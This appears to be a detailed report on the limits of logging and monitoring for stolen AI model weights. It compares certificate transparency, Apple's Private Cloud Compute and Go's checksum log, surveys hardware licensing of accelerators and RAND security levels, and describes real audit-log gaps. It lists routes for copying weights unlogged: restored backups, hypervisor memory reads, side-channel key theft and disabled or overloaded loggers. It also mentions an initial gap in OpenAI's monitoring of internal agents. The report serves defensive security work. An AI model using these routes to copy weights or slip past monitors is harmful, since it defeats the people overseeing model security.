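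Monitors also have to compare the tree heads from every cosigner that browsers accept. If they watch only one mirror, an authority could show that mirror a tree without the forged entry and send the entry to another mirror. Once monitors find the conflict, browser makers can block the affected serial numbers and would probably stop trusting the authority, but customers may already have accepted the certificate.

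The July version of the IETF draft covers two further ways around the monitors. In one, a dishonest authority exploits its ability to start a new numbered log if an old one breaks. It might put a forged entry in a log with a very high number, which no monitor would check. The draft therefore recommends that browsers or cosigners accept only a limited range of log numbers.

An authority could also log a certificate that creates a conventional subordinate authority. Monitors would see that certificate, but not the ones the subordinate authority signed. Browser makers can prevent this by forbidding subordinate authorities or limiting the domains they may cover, provided that browsers enforce the rule themselves.

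The draft lets software with no transparency requirement check only the authority's signature, as many programs do with conventional certificates today. If the bank's payment program worked this way, it would accept the forged certificate from the private tree. The authority would have logged the certificate, as the design requires, but nobody outside the authority would know this version of the log existed.

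## Why stolen model weights work without a log entry

Browsers fill the certificate logs by refusing certificates that lack SCTs. Refusal forces a cheater to log an object only under three conditions:

1. The object is useless to the cheater until a relying party accepts it.
2. The cheater does not control the relying party.
3. The relying party accepts the object only with evidence of logging.

A forged certificate meets all three conditions when the attacker wants to fool the bank's customers. The certificate is useless until a customer's browser accepts it. The browser runs on the customer's computer and follows rules that the browser's maker wrote, and those rules require SCTs. Each exception in the previous section fails one of the conditions. The payment program doesn't require evidence of logging, and an intruder who installs a private authority on someone's computer has taken control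 of the relying party.

### A copy of the weights needs nobody's acceptance

The thief with the eighth copy loads the file into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations. Software then combines the numbers in the file with the numbers that represent a prompt. This calculation does not depend on where the file came from, so it produces the same kind of answers as the company's own servers.

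A thief who steals model weights doesn't need a particular manufacturer's chips to run them. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), operators in China have begun running leading models with published weights on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Moving a model to a different chip can take engineering work but doesn't require the developer's permission.

The company could write its serving software to look for a log entry before loading the model, but the thief would delete that check or use other software. Customers keep the browser's check for a log entry because it protects them from forgers, but the thief would want to remove a check that blocks the stolen weights.

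A thief who sells access to a stolen model needs customers, who might want to know where it came from. Developers can prepare for this by hiding a watermark in the weights. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, drones and other devices, explains that a shared watermark identifies only the developer, so tracing a leak to one device requires a different fingerprint in each device's copy. Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint stops a thief who uses the model privately, as an intelligence service probably would.

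#### Locking the weights to a machine

Engineers have also tried to make copied weights useless. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes how to train a neural network to be accurate only when a signal from a particular device accompanies each input. Without the signal, its accuracy drops so far that a stolen copy is worth little. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists three other methods:

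- The company encrypts the weights, and only a protected part of an approved processor can decrypt them.
- The calculation depends on tiny physical differences between chips, so the weights work properly only on the matching chip.
- The manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the silicon.

If model weights are locked to certain machines, a stolen copy is useless without one of those machines for as long as the lock holds. But the machine will run the model whether or not anyone has logged the access, unless its designers also make it check for a log entry.

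The lock also has to cover every usable copy. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* distinguishes an attacker who copies a locked model from one who recovers usable weights. Revoking keys can cut off the first attacker, but it can't stop the second from using the extracted weights. A company that encrypts its weights or builds them into silicon starts with an ordinary file, which a thief could take instead.

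### Apple's servers and the log of their software

Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself. Its servers have to decrypt these requests to answer them, so users need some assurance about what software the servers run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device checks this before sending anything:

1. The server's hardware measures the software that is running, by hashing it, and signs a statement containing the results.
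2. The user's device compares those hashes with the software releases in a public append-only log.
3. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that this server can read it. If they don't, the server gets nothing it can read.

Suppose an administrator wants to install a secret version of the software that saves people's requests. The administrator has to put that version's hash in the log, or the servers will receive no requests to save. Protected hardware on each server holds the decryption keys and prevents anyone from copying them to a machine with different software.

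This forces the hashes of all the code on the servers into the log. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but may take up to 90 days after logging it. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple's builds are not fully reproducible, so outside researchers cannot compile reviewed source code and confirm that it gives the logged hash. They have to study the compiled program instead.

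The log contains no record of users' requests. Apple deliberately left general-purpose logging off the servers so that neither a mistake nor a curious employee could expose what users typed. The log also wouldn't show that someone had copied a model's weights from wherever Apple stores them, because copying a file is not a software release.

The relying party's independence depends on whom the user suspects. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* praises the design because the user's device, not Apple, decides whether a server is acceptable. That decision is independent of an intruder or a rogue administrator, who controls some servers but not users' iPhones. But Apple also writes the iPhones' software, and could in principle release an update that skips the check. Researchers might find the change if they looked for it.

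In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. This record does not show what anyone did with the hardware. The paper also says that Apple would phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

### The Go checksum database

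Go programmers build their software partly from modules, which are packages of code that other people have published. An attacker who breaks into a module's host website could give one victim different code from everyone else. In *Proposal*, Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed a public log to prevent this. Each entry contains the hash of one version of one module.

When a developer adds a module to a project, the go command, Go's standard build tool, downloads the code and its entry from the log. Go's launch announcement explains that the command checks inclusion and consistency proofs before relying on the entry, so it does the Merkle-tree calculations that browsers avoid. If the hash in the entry doesn't match the downloaded code, the build stops. It also stops if the log doesn't respond, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by blocking the connection.

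Authors don't have to submit their modules to the log. The first time a developer looks up a version, the log's server fetches it and adds an entry before replying. Everyone who checks that version afterwards has to get the same code. That code may still be malicious, since Cox and Valsorda define a correct download only as the one that everybody else receives.

Go's log leaves out private modules. Companies list these in a setting so that the go command doesn't send their names to a public server, and a developer can use the same setting to turn off the check for every module. Most developers have no reason to do this, because altered code would harm them. In Go's current source code, the command checks the log when it downloads a new version of Go's own build tools, even if the developer has turned checking off.

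The log doesn't record downloads either. After the first check, the go command saves the hash in the project and stops consulting the log for that version. Cox and Valsorda wanted the server to receive as little information as possible about who uses which modules, since a history of lookups would show what developers were working on.

### Logs of objects and logs of events

Certificates, software releases and Go modules are objects that still exist when somebody wants to use them, so a relying party can check them for evidence of logging at that point.

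A stolen copy of a model's weights is identical to the copies recorded in the log, and nothing in the file shows whether the copying was logged. Suppose the company had published the hash of its weights in a public log. A customer's auditor could use that entry to check which model the company was running. But the thief's copy has the same hash, so the same inclusion proof would be valid for it. The entry shows that the model exists and has not changed, regardless of who holds it.

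Some events produce an object that somebody checks later. A newly issued certificate, for example, carries signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for browsers to check. A company can create a similar check for reads of encrypted weights by releasing the decryption key only after logging the request, but anyone who keeps the decrypted weights no longer needs the key.

| Log | Relying party | What refusal forces into the log | What can stay out |
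|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | The browser | Publicly trusted certificates that browsers will accept, if the logs keep their promises | Certificates for software that doesn't check SCTs |
| Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Hashes of the software on servers that receive requests | The requests, and copies of the model |
| Go checksum database | The go command | Hashes of public module versions that developers check | Private modules, and who downloaded what |
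| Log of access to weights | None | Nothing | Any read or copy that the logging component doesn't record |

### Hardware that runs only authorised models

The best counterproposal is to make accelerators the relying party for weights, so that they run only models their operators have permission to use. A stolen copy would then be as useless as a certificate without signed certificate timestamps (SCTs).

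*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a research design for a single-device version, which a manufacturer could use to stop resellers from running unapproved language models on its devices. A protected part of the processor checks the loaded weights for a watermark and shuts down any model that lacks it. The design assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with that part of the processor and that the operating system behaves as intended.

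*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a more general scheme for data centres. When an operator loads a model, it must declare whether it is training or running the model and where in memory the weights will be. System software then checks that the model has the required properties, such as acceptable results on safety tests. The chips verify the system software when they start up, so that the operator can't replace it unnoticed. They could also keep a permanent count of any time they spent running unapproved software. Attackers have bypassed earlier hardware protections of this kind.

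A stolen copy has the same hash and test results as the original, so it would pass a check against a register of approved models. To block stolen copies, the system software would also have to require a licence naming the operator or the machine, with evidence that the licence was in a public log. A thief would then have to apply for a licence in public or find hardware that didn't require one. As with unlogged certificates, if the software refused to run the copy, the company wouldn't learn from the refusal alone that somebody had copied the weights.

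#### How soon it could work

Cloud companies can refuse to run unlicensed models. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of controlling AI hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rated this one ready for use. The five companies that own the most AI computing power (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If they all refused, a criminal group without its own accelerators would have far fewer places to run a stolen model. But Ansari notes that this method doesn't cover computers on a customer's own premises, and that customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules.

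Closing those gaps requires controls in the chips themselves. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid cryptographic licence. In one version that Ansari discusses, a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. O'Gara and colleagues add that nobody has yet settled how to protect the chips against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, including states.

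#### How much of the world's hardware it would have to cover

A thief needs only enough uncontrolled hardware to run one copy of the model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a one-terabyte model with some room to spare. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If all of them were like the H100, a control scheme would have to cover more than 99.9999% of them to ensure that fewer than 16 were left uncontrolled. Lower coverage would still stop some thieves, because uncontrolled chips scattered among many owners are of little use to any one owner.

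Inspectors would struggle to find the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has the same kind of air conditioning as many commercial buildings. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which can run smaller models.

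Most proposals for controlling AI chips aim to prevent large training runs, which need far more hardware than running a finished model. One of the strictest is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would monitor groups of chips with the power of 16 H100s or more, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. This rule would work against a stolen model too, but only on chips that the inspectors knew about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that the treaty's checks are only as effective as their coverage of the total stock of chips, and leaves open how much they could cover.

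#### Chips that a rival state makes for itself

A government that wanted to use stolen weights could order its own chipmakers to leave out the licence check. It would then control the relying party, so the check would fail for the same reason as one on the thief's own computer. Other countries could withhold licences only from the chips they had sold it. A treaty might bring the government's own chips under control, but the government would have to agree to let foreigners inspect them or switch them off, which Ansari expects many states to reject.

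China already has such a supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centres to buy domestic ones. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's frontier chips to Chinese owners, a lower figure probably in part because the data they used cover only one Chinese manufacturer, Huawei.

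These chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. That is a serious handicap for training a new model, but running a stolen one takes much less computing power. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the performance of an H100, so about 32 of them would match the 16 H100s in the example above.

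## Ways to copy weights that an access log does not see

Stolen weights can run on a thief's own hardware without a log entry, so the AI company has to record the copying when it happens. Its access log covers only access through components that write to the log, and over time the weights are also held in many places those components do not cover.

### From checkpoint to chip

At a typical AI company, the weights of a large model go through these stages:

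1. During training, a program regularly saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A long training run can leave many checkpoints.
2. After training, the company puts the finished weights in a storage system and encrypts them. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
3. The storage system keeps replicas in case a disk fails, and a backup program makes further copies elsewhere.
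4. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' prompts, fetch the weights over the network.
5. Each server decrypts the weights into its main memory, known as host memory.
6. The server passes the weights on to the memory of its accelerators. A large model needs several accelerators, each holding part of the weights.

RAND lists five settings in which a company may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service and a customer's own premises. Each setting can have its own servers, backups and copies in memory.

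An access log normally sits at either the storage interface or the key service. The storage interface is the program that handles requests to read stored files, and a log there can record the account, the file and the time. A log at the key service can record who asked for the decryption key and when.

When an inference server starts up, the storage log records its access to the encrypted weights file, and the key service's log records its access to the key. The server may then keep the decrypted weights in memory for weeks, and neither log records what anyone does with them there. If the server also keeps the key, it can decrypt the file again without another entry in the key service's log.

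### The routes and the nearest logged event

Any route in this table could explain the eighth copy. The last column gives the closest event that some log might contain, although that log may not be the access log and the entry may not mention the weights.

| Route | What it bypasses | Nearest event that a log might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a backup | The storage interface | The backup program's original read, or the restoration in the backup system's own log |
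| Taking a snapshot of a whole disk | The storage interface | The snapshot, in the storage system's administrative log |
| Copying an old checkpoint | Any log that doesn't cover the place where it was left | The training program saving the checkpoint |
| Reading host memory with administrative or debugging tools | The storage interface and the key service | The administrator's login, or the server's earlier request for the weights |
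| Reading a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor | All logging inside the virtual machine | An action in the hypervisor's management log |
| Reading accelerator memory | The storage interface and the key service | The start of a program on that accelerator |
| Decrypting a copied file with a stolen key | The key service | The read of the encrypted file, if it used the storage interface |
| Removing a disk | All logging of software requests | Someone entering the room, or an alert about a missing disk |
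| Disabling or altering the logging component | The log writer itself | A change to its settings, or a missed heartbeat |
| Copying from a machine that read the weights legitimately | The storage interface and the key service | The first read |

### Copies outside the main store

RAND's list of attack vectors, or ways an attacker could steal the weights, includes additional, less secure copies. A company may make such a copy on purpose, such as a backup, and protect it less well than the original. It may also keep copies by accident, such as leftover checkpoints or a researcher's copy that was meant to be temporary.

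Entry d6 in Tuesday's access log records the backup because the backup program read the weights through the storage interface. If someone restores that backup to another machine six months later, the access-control program is not involved. Only the backup system could record the restoration, so an auditor given only the access log would not learn of it.

A snapshot captures a whole disk at one moment. The storage system may record that an administrator took one, but probably under the disk's name rather than the model's. An investigator would need to know what was on the disk that day to recognise the snapshot as a copy of the weights.

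Old checkpoints may date from before the company set up its access log. A checkpoint from late in training can be nearly as capable as the finished model. If it was saved before the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, it will lack that training.

A thief may not need an exact copy. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If the company stores its weights at 16 bits each, the rounded version is a quarter of the size. It also has a different hash, so the company would not find it by searching its network for files with the original hash.

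### Access below the logging component

The storage interface can record only the requests it receives. Someone with full administrative rights on the storage server can often read the disks without sending the interface a request. On an inference server, an administrator can read the memory of running programs.

Many companies use software called a hypervisor to divide one physical computer into several virtual machines. The hypervisor controls the memory of every virtual machine, so unless the hardware prevents it, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the weights from that memory. Programs inside the virtual machine, including any logging program, may not detect this.

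Engineers also have legitimate reasons to look at the weights. RAND warns that many existing workflows give people full access to them, including workflows that use popular software for debugging or for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. A log that records only the start of a debugging session would not show whether the engineer examined a few numbers or saved them all.

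The company can encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, but it generally has to decrypt them for the accelerators to compute with them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore want accelerators to deny the host access to sensitive memory, whatever software the host is running. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a protected part of the host's processor for this, and that the commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks.

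Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone who controls the host might combine several permitted operations to get data out. The log would be accurate and contain nothing forbidden, so an auditor would have to work out what the operations achieved together.

### Stolen keys, removed disks and disabled logging

Electronic equipment can leak information through side channels, such as its power use or radio emissions. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to steal a whole model this way, because side channels carry too little data. But a 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes. A thief who got the key this way and had an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup could decrypt them elsewhere, and the key service would receive no request to log.

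Unlike a log at the storage interface, a log at the key service can cover encrypted copies that the company has lost track of, as long as nobody can decrypt them without requesting the key. Its disadvantage is that it covers none of these copies once the key leaks.

A person who takes a disk out of a server makes no request that an access log could record. Encryption helps if the thief can't get the key, but RAND cautions that it isn't enough by itself, because someone with physical access can often tamper with equipment and collect the data later.

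Disks that contain weights may also leave the building legitimately. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each within one facility. A transfer between enclaves that exceeds a limit on outbound data would have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. An access log could record someone writing the weights to a disk, but the company would need a separate record of who carried the disk, where it went and whether anyone copied it on the way.

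An intruder who disables the logging component can use the ordinary path to the weights without leaving an entry. RAND asks companies to record access to any code or settings that affect the system's security, so switching off the log should produce an entry. This works if a different component writes the entry, or if the logging component writes it before stopping, but an intruder who already controls both components can prevent it.

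### When the first read is logged correctly

Entries d4 and d5 record copies sent to the team that tests the model. Suppose an engineer on that team then copied the file from the team's server to the machine that nobody can identify. The log would have seven correct entries for the seven reads the storage server handled that day, but none for the engineer's copy.

Tuesday's log is complete if the company defines an event as a read from the storage server, but it is missing an entry for the eighth copy if an event is the making of a copy. Better logging at the storage server would not have recorded that copy, because the engineer made it without using the server. The engineer could make more copies the same way.

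The seven entries can't show how many copies now exist, but they would still help an investigation. If the thief used no other route, the eighth copy must have come from one of the machines they list, so investigators could start by examining those.

A machine that reads the weights may also belong to another organisation. Developers sometimes hire outside evaluators to test their models, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes levels of access for them. The deepest level, white-box access, includes the weights. If the evaluator runs the model on its own computers, the developer's log may not record anything after the delivery. The evaluator would then have to log any later copies, and the developer would have to trust that log or check it.

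Like RAND, Hurel and colleagues treat stealing a model separately from reconstructing its capabilities, because reconstruction doesn't copy the file.

### What RAND's security levels require

Much of the current thinking on this subject comes from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, including stolen passwords, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and bribery. Almost all have precedents in attacks on real systems, though often the target was not an AI model.

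Some attacks on the list do appear in the log. An employee who takes a bribe may read the weights through the normal interface, and the access will be logged correctly under that employee's name. An intruder with a stolen password also leaves an entry, but under the name of the password's owner. In both cases the log is complete, but the company still has to recognise that the access was improper.

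The study also defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Logging | Coverage of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account accessed the weights, or the storage unit they are in, and when | Most copies are with a cloud provider, but others may exist elsewhere |
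| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Every sensitive interaction, in a log that nobody can edit | The rules apply to every copy on the company's network |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Each authorised copy of the full weights, after several people approve it | A few centrally managed locations |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Monitoring logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing | Only protected machines, physically separate from other systems |
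| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | No major addition | Only a completely isolated network or specialised secure hardware |

SL1 allows a company to log access to the storage unit as a whole. Such an entry shows that someone opened the unit, but not necessarily which model they read or whether they copied anything.

SL2 is the first level that requires the company to either prevent copies that break its rules or search its network for them regularly. The company can compare the results of a search with its log, but the search covers only machines the company knows about and can reach. It would miss a disk in a drawer or a copy on an evaluator's server. SL2 is also not meant to stop insiders, who have the best opportunity to copy the weights again after a logged read.

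At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff, because it makes copying trivial. Staff have to use software that makes the weights hard to extract, or work on an isolated network. RAND also suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make full copies. These restrictions prevent unlogged copying after the first read much more effectively than another log entry would, since the engineer's machine never holds the file. They also rule out many of the tools researchers use now. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how few people should have access, and some thought that sharp cuts were neither necessary nor feasible.

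The SL4 measures include sending log entries through a one-way link to a separate network. An intruder on the main network then can't edit past entries, but can still prevent new ones from being written. Another SL4 measure, more useful for completeness, is to have the security team try to smuggle data out of the protected machines and close any routes it finds. These tests can reveal an unrecorded path before a thief uses it, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that no such path exists.

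RAND offers these levels as benchmarks, not as a certification standard. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

### What companies and governments have asked for since

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that twelve AI companies had published policies on severe risks from their models by December 2025, and that eleven of those policies covered the security of weights (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

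The policies differ in how specific they are:

- Anthropic's policy calls for audits that sample its security controls to check that they work. It also requires the company to document how models on a partner's machines will meet the same standard.
- OpenAI's policy lists access management and auditing among the practices required for models with high-risk capabilities.
- Meta's policy limits access to a core research team or, for the most dangerous models, a small number of experts.

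The passages METR quotes from these three policies don't mention logging each copy. They are short extracts, so the companies may well require it elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's policy, which uses security levels in line with RAND's, recommends SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research. A company that followed RAND's SL2 benchmarks would log every sensitive interaction and apply its rules to every copy. But Google DeepMind treats the levels as goals and expects the measures for reaching them to change, so naming a level doesn't commit the company to either practice.

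In the European Union, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. According to an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), the code's security measures include protecting unreleased weights and defending against insiders. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that do not follow the code can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. The European Commission has been able to enforce that law since 2 August 2026.

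The code requires signatories to keep protecting a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public. For other models, the duty continues after the company stops offering them to customers. Forgotten backups therefore matter as much as the copies in use, because a company can't securely delete a copy it doesn't know it has.

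The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires every system that needs direct access to a protected model's weights to be inside a Weight Enclave, whether it trains the model, runs it or helps researchers study it. But the company decides which models qualify for this protection. If it protected a finished model but overlooked a late checkpoint, a nearly equivalent copy could be stored outside the enclaves without breaking the rule.

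The draft explicitly requires a tamper-evident log of attestations, which are a chip's signed statements of what software it is running. Such a log could reveal that someone had loaded unapproved software onto an accelerator, but it would not list copies of the weights. The draft has no general section on audit logs, but this doesn't imply that access logs are unnecessary. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and companies are also expected to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

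Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it, which suggests that companies are unlikely to do so alone.

The tools for checking a company's claims are also unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed to work on. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the auditing recommendation.

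## Cases in which audit logs missed events

AI companies generally keep the access logs for their model weights private, so the cases below all come from other systems, where gaps are better documented. Several resemble ways that weights could leave a company without being logged.

### What CloudTrail leaves out by default

CloudTrail, an AWS service, protects the integrity of its log files well by signing a digest of them every hour. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, this protection is on by default for new trails created in AWS's web console. (A trail is the setting that tells CloudTrail which events to deliver and where.) AWS also supplies a command that detects changed or deleted log files and digests, but it checks only log files that a digest lists.

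Whether a CloudTrail log is complete depends on a separate setting. CloudTrail distinguishes management events, such as creating a storage area or changing its permissions, from data events, which are operations on or inside a resource. Reading a file from S3, Amazon's storage service, is a data event called GetObject. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that trails do not log data events by default and that customers pay extra to log them.

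Suppose the AI company kept its weights in S3 and left a new CloudTrail trail at its default settings. If people and programs downloaded the weights eight times on the Tuesday, the log would contain none of those downloads. AWS's validation command would still find every digest valid and correctly report that nobody had altered the log files. By default, the trail also omits calls that read a disk snapshot block by block.

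The company could close this gap by turning on data event logging for the storage area that holds the weights. AWS lets customers filter data events by name to control costs. A company that logged uploads and deletions but filtered out GetObject events would record every change to the weights but no downloads.

AWS decides which calls count as data events and sometimes reclassifies them. In April 2025, Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, warned AWS about a call that lists the resources in a customer's account. An intruder could use the call to explore the account, and most customers would have no record of it because AWS classified it as a data event. AWS then reclassified it as a management event.

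### AWS interfaces that left no record

CloudTrail did not log some calls, regardless of the customer's settings. Datadog Security Labs' *AWS CloudTrail vulnerability* (2023) describes one such case in IAM, the service that controls who may do what in an AWS account. The researchers noticed that AWS's web console sent some browser requests to an undocumented service called iamadmin. When they sent their own requests to iamadmin, they received the information they asked for, but CloudTrail recorded nothing. It did record the equivalent request made through the documented interface.

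They found 13 calls of this kind. The calls only read information, such as which groups a user belonged to, and the caller still needed permission. But an intruder with a stolen account could have used them to explore a company's systems without leaving a trace in CloudTrail. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, could have missed the intruder too, because it relies on CloudTrail's records.

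Datadog reported on 10 March 2022 that CloudTrail was not recording certain calls, and AWS fixed the problem on 24 October. The gap had existed for an unknown time before the report. Datadog mentions no attack that exploited it, but CloudTrail would not have recorded the calls made in one. Integrity checks would not have detected the gap, because the log files were intact and had never contained the calls.

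In January 2023, Datadog Security Labs (2023) reported two more logging gaps, in AWS's Service Catalog and Control Tower, that could leave changes as well as reads unlogged. AWS fixed both within two weeks. That June, Datadog found another two, in Cost Explorer and Route 53 Resolver, which AWS had fixed by 7 August.

Datadog's researchers presumed that AWS had built the iamadmin API to make its console faster, since a single request could cover 50 users. Engineers at an AI company might likewise build a faster way for an internal tool to read the model weights and forget to connect it to the access log.

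Systems that monitor AI agents can have similar gaps. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents did not at first cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs it collects for customers. According to a Microsoft notice quoted by Business Insider, a bug between 2 and 19 September caused some of the company's internal monitoring agents, which collect log data, to malfunction while uploading it. Mitiga, a security company, reported that the problem lasted until 3 October for some services.

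The affected products included Entra, which manages users' identities, and Sentinel, which companies use to look for attacks. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Customer Security Logs Misplaced Due to Vulnerability* reports that the bug arose while Microsoft was fixing a different flaw in its log collection. Microsoft described the result as "partially incomplete log data" for certain services. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had reversed the change that caused the bug and informed every affected customer.

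Microsoft said that the loss was unrelated to a security breach, and Business Insider found no evidence of attacks resulting from it. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators would have looked for such evidence in the missing records, among other places.

The records disappeared before they reached Microsoft's central logging platform, so hashes computed there would have matched everything that arrived. Sequence numbers assigned by the services that created the records might have revealed the gaps. Microsoft said in its notice that the problem had not interrupted any customer-facing service, so the services kept running with incomplete logs. A fail-closed design, which halts a service when its logging fails, would have stopped them.

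### Records dropped under heavy load

A logging program that is working as designed can also lose records when it is overloaded. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in programs that log system calls, the requests that software makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The seven stress tests, each run 30 times, included a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel.

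| Logging program | Cryptographic protection | Records lost across the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with protection added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro, the team's own program | Yes | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2 lost more than 90% of the records in six of the seven tests. It builds on Auditd, Linux's standard logging program, which discards records when it can't keep up. The cryptographic work delays records on their way to storage, which increases the losses. Adding tamper protection to eAudit caused it to lose far more of the log, the clearest example of this effect.

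Nitro reduces the overhead of protecting records. Each processor core signs its own records without waiting for the others, and the program moves records to storage less often, in batches timed so that its buffers don't overflow.

QuickLog2 combines the tags of all its records into one. If the program drops a record after signing it, the final tag no longer matches. The auditor sees the same failure as after tampering and cannot tell which record is missing. If the program drops a record before signing it, every check passes, so the auditor would not notice the loss.

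These results are for the heaviest load the team tested, and ordinary work would probably cause smaller losses. A log of access to model weights also has far fewer events to record than a log of every system call. But if a company sends both logs through the same program, that program could drop the record of someone copying the weights. An intruder might create a heavy load on purpose.

### Copilot's unnamed files

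Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. The audit log normally shows which file it opened and for whom. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing a product that used the log when he noticed by chance that this information was sometimes missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that anyone could cause the omission by asking Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it.

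Korman describes the resulting log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more specifically that the audit event was missing information, and heise online's *AI assistant* also reports an empty entry. Copilot apparently recorded that a conversation had taken place but did not name the file, so an investigator who searched the log for that file would find no sign that Copilot had read it.

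Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem about a year earlier, so it had probably existed for at least a year. On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, so they might have gaps in their logs and no reason to look for them.

An integrity check would have passed, because nobody had changed the entries after Copilot wrote them. A monitor could have searched for entries with no file name, but people also ask Copilot questions that don't involve a file, so the suspicious entries might not have stood out.

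Customers can't always rely on documentation to know what a log covers. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants, were not logged even though Microsoft had listed them as logged.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

The case that most resembles a theft of weights is the theft of a signing key from Microsoft. Microsoft's mail service accepts signed tokens as proof of who is logging in, so anyone with the right key can forge a token and read someone else's mail. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 did this with a key that Microsoft created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a report from a US government inquiry, links the group to China. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals,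 and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) explained that, because of its log retention policies, the company had no logs with specific evidence of the group's theft of the key. Microsoft thought the key had probably been in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Engineers had supposedly moved the dump from an isolated network to a less protected one for debugging. A crashed inference server might leave a similar copy of model weights.

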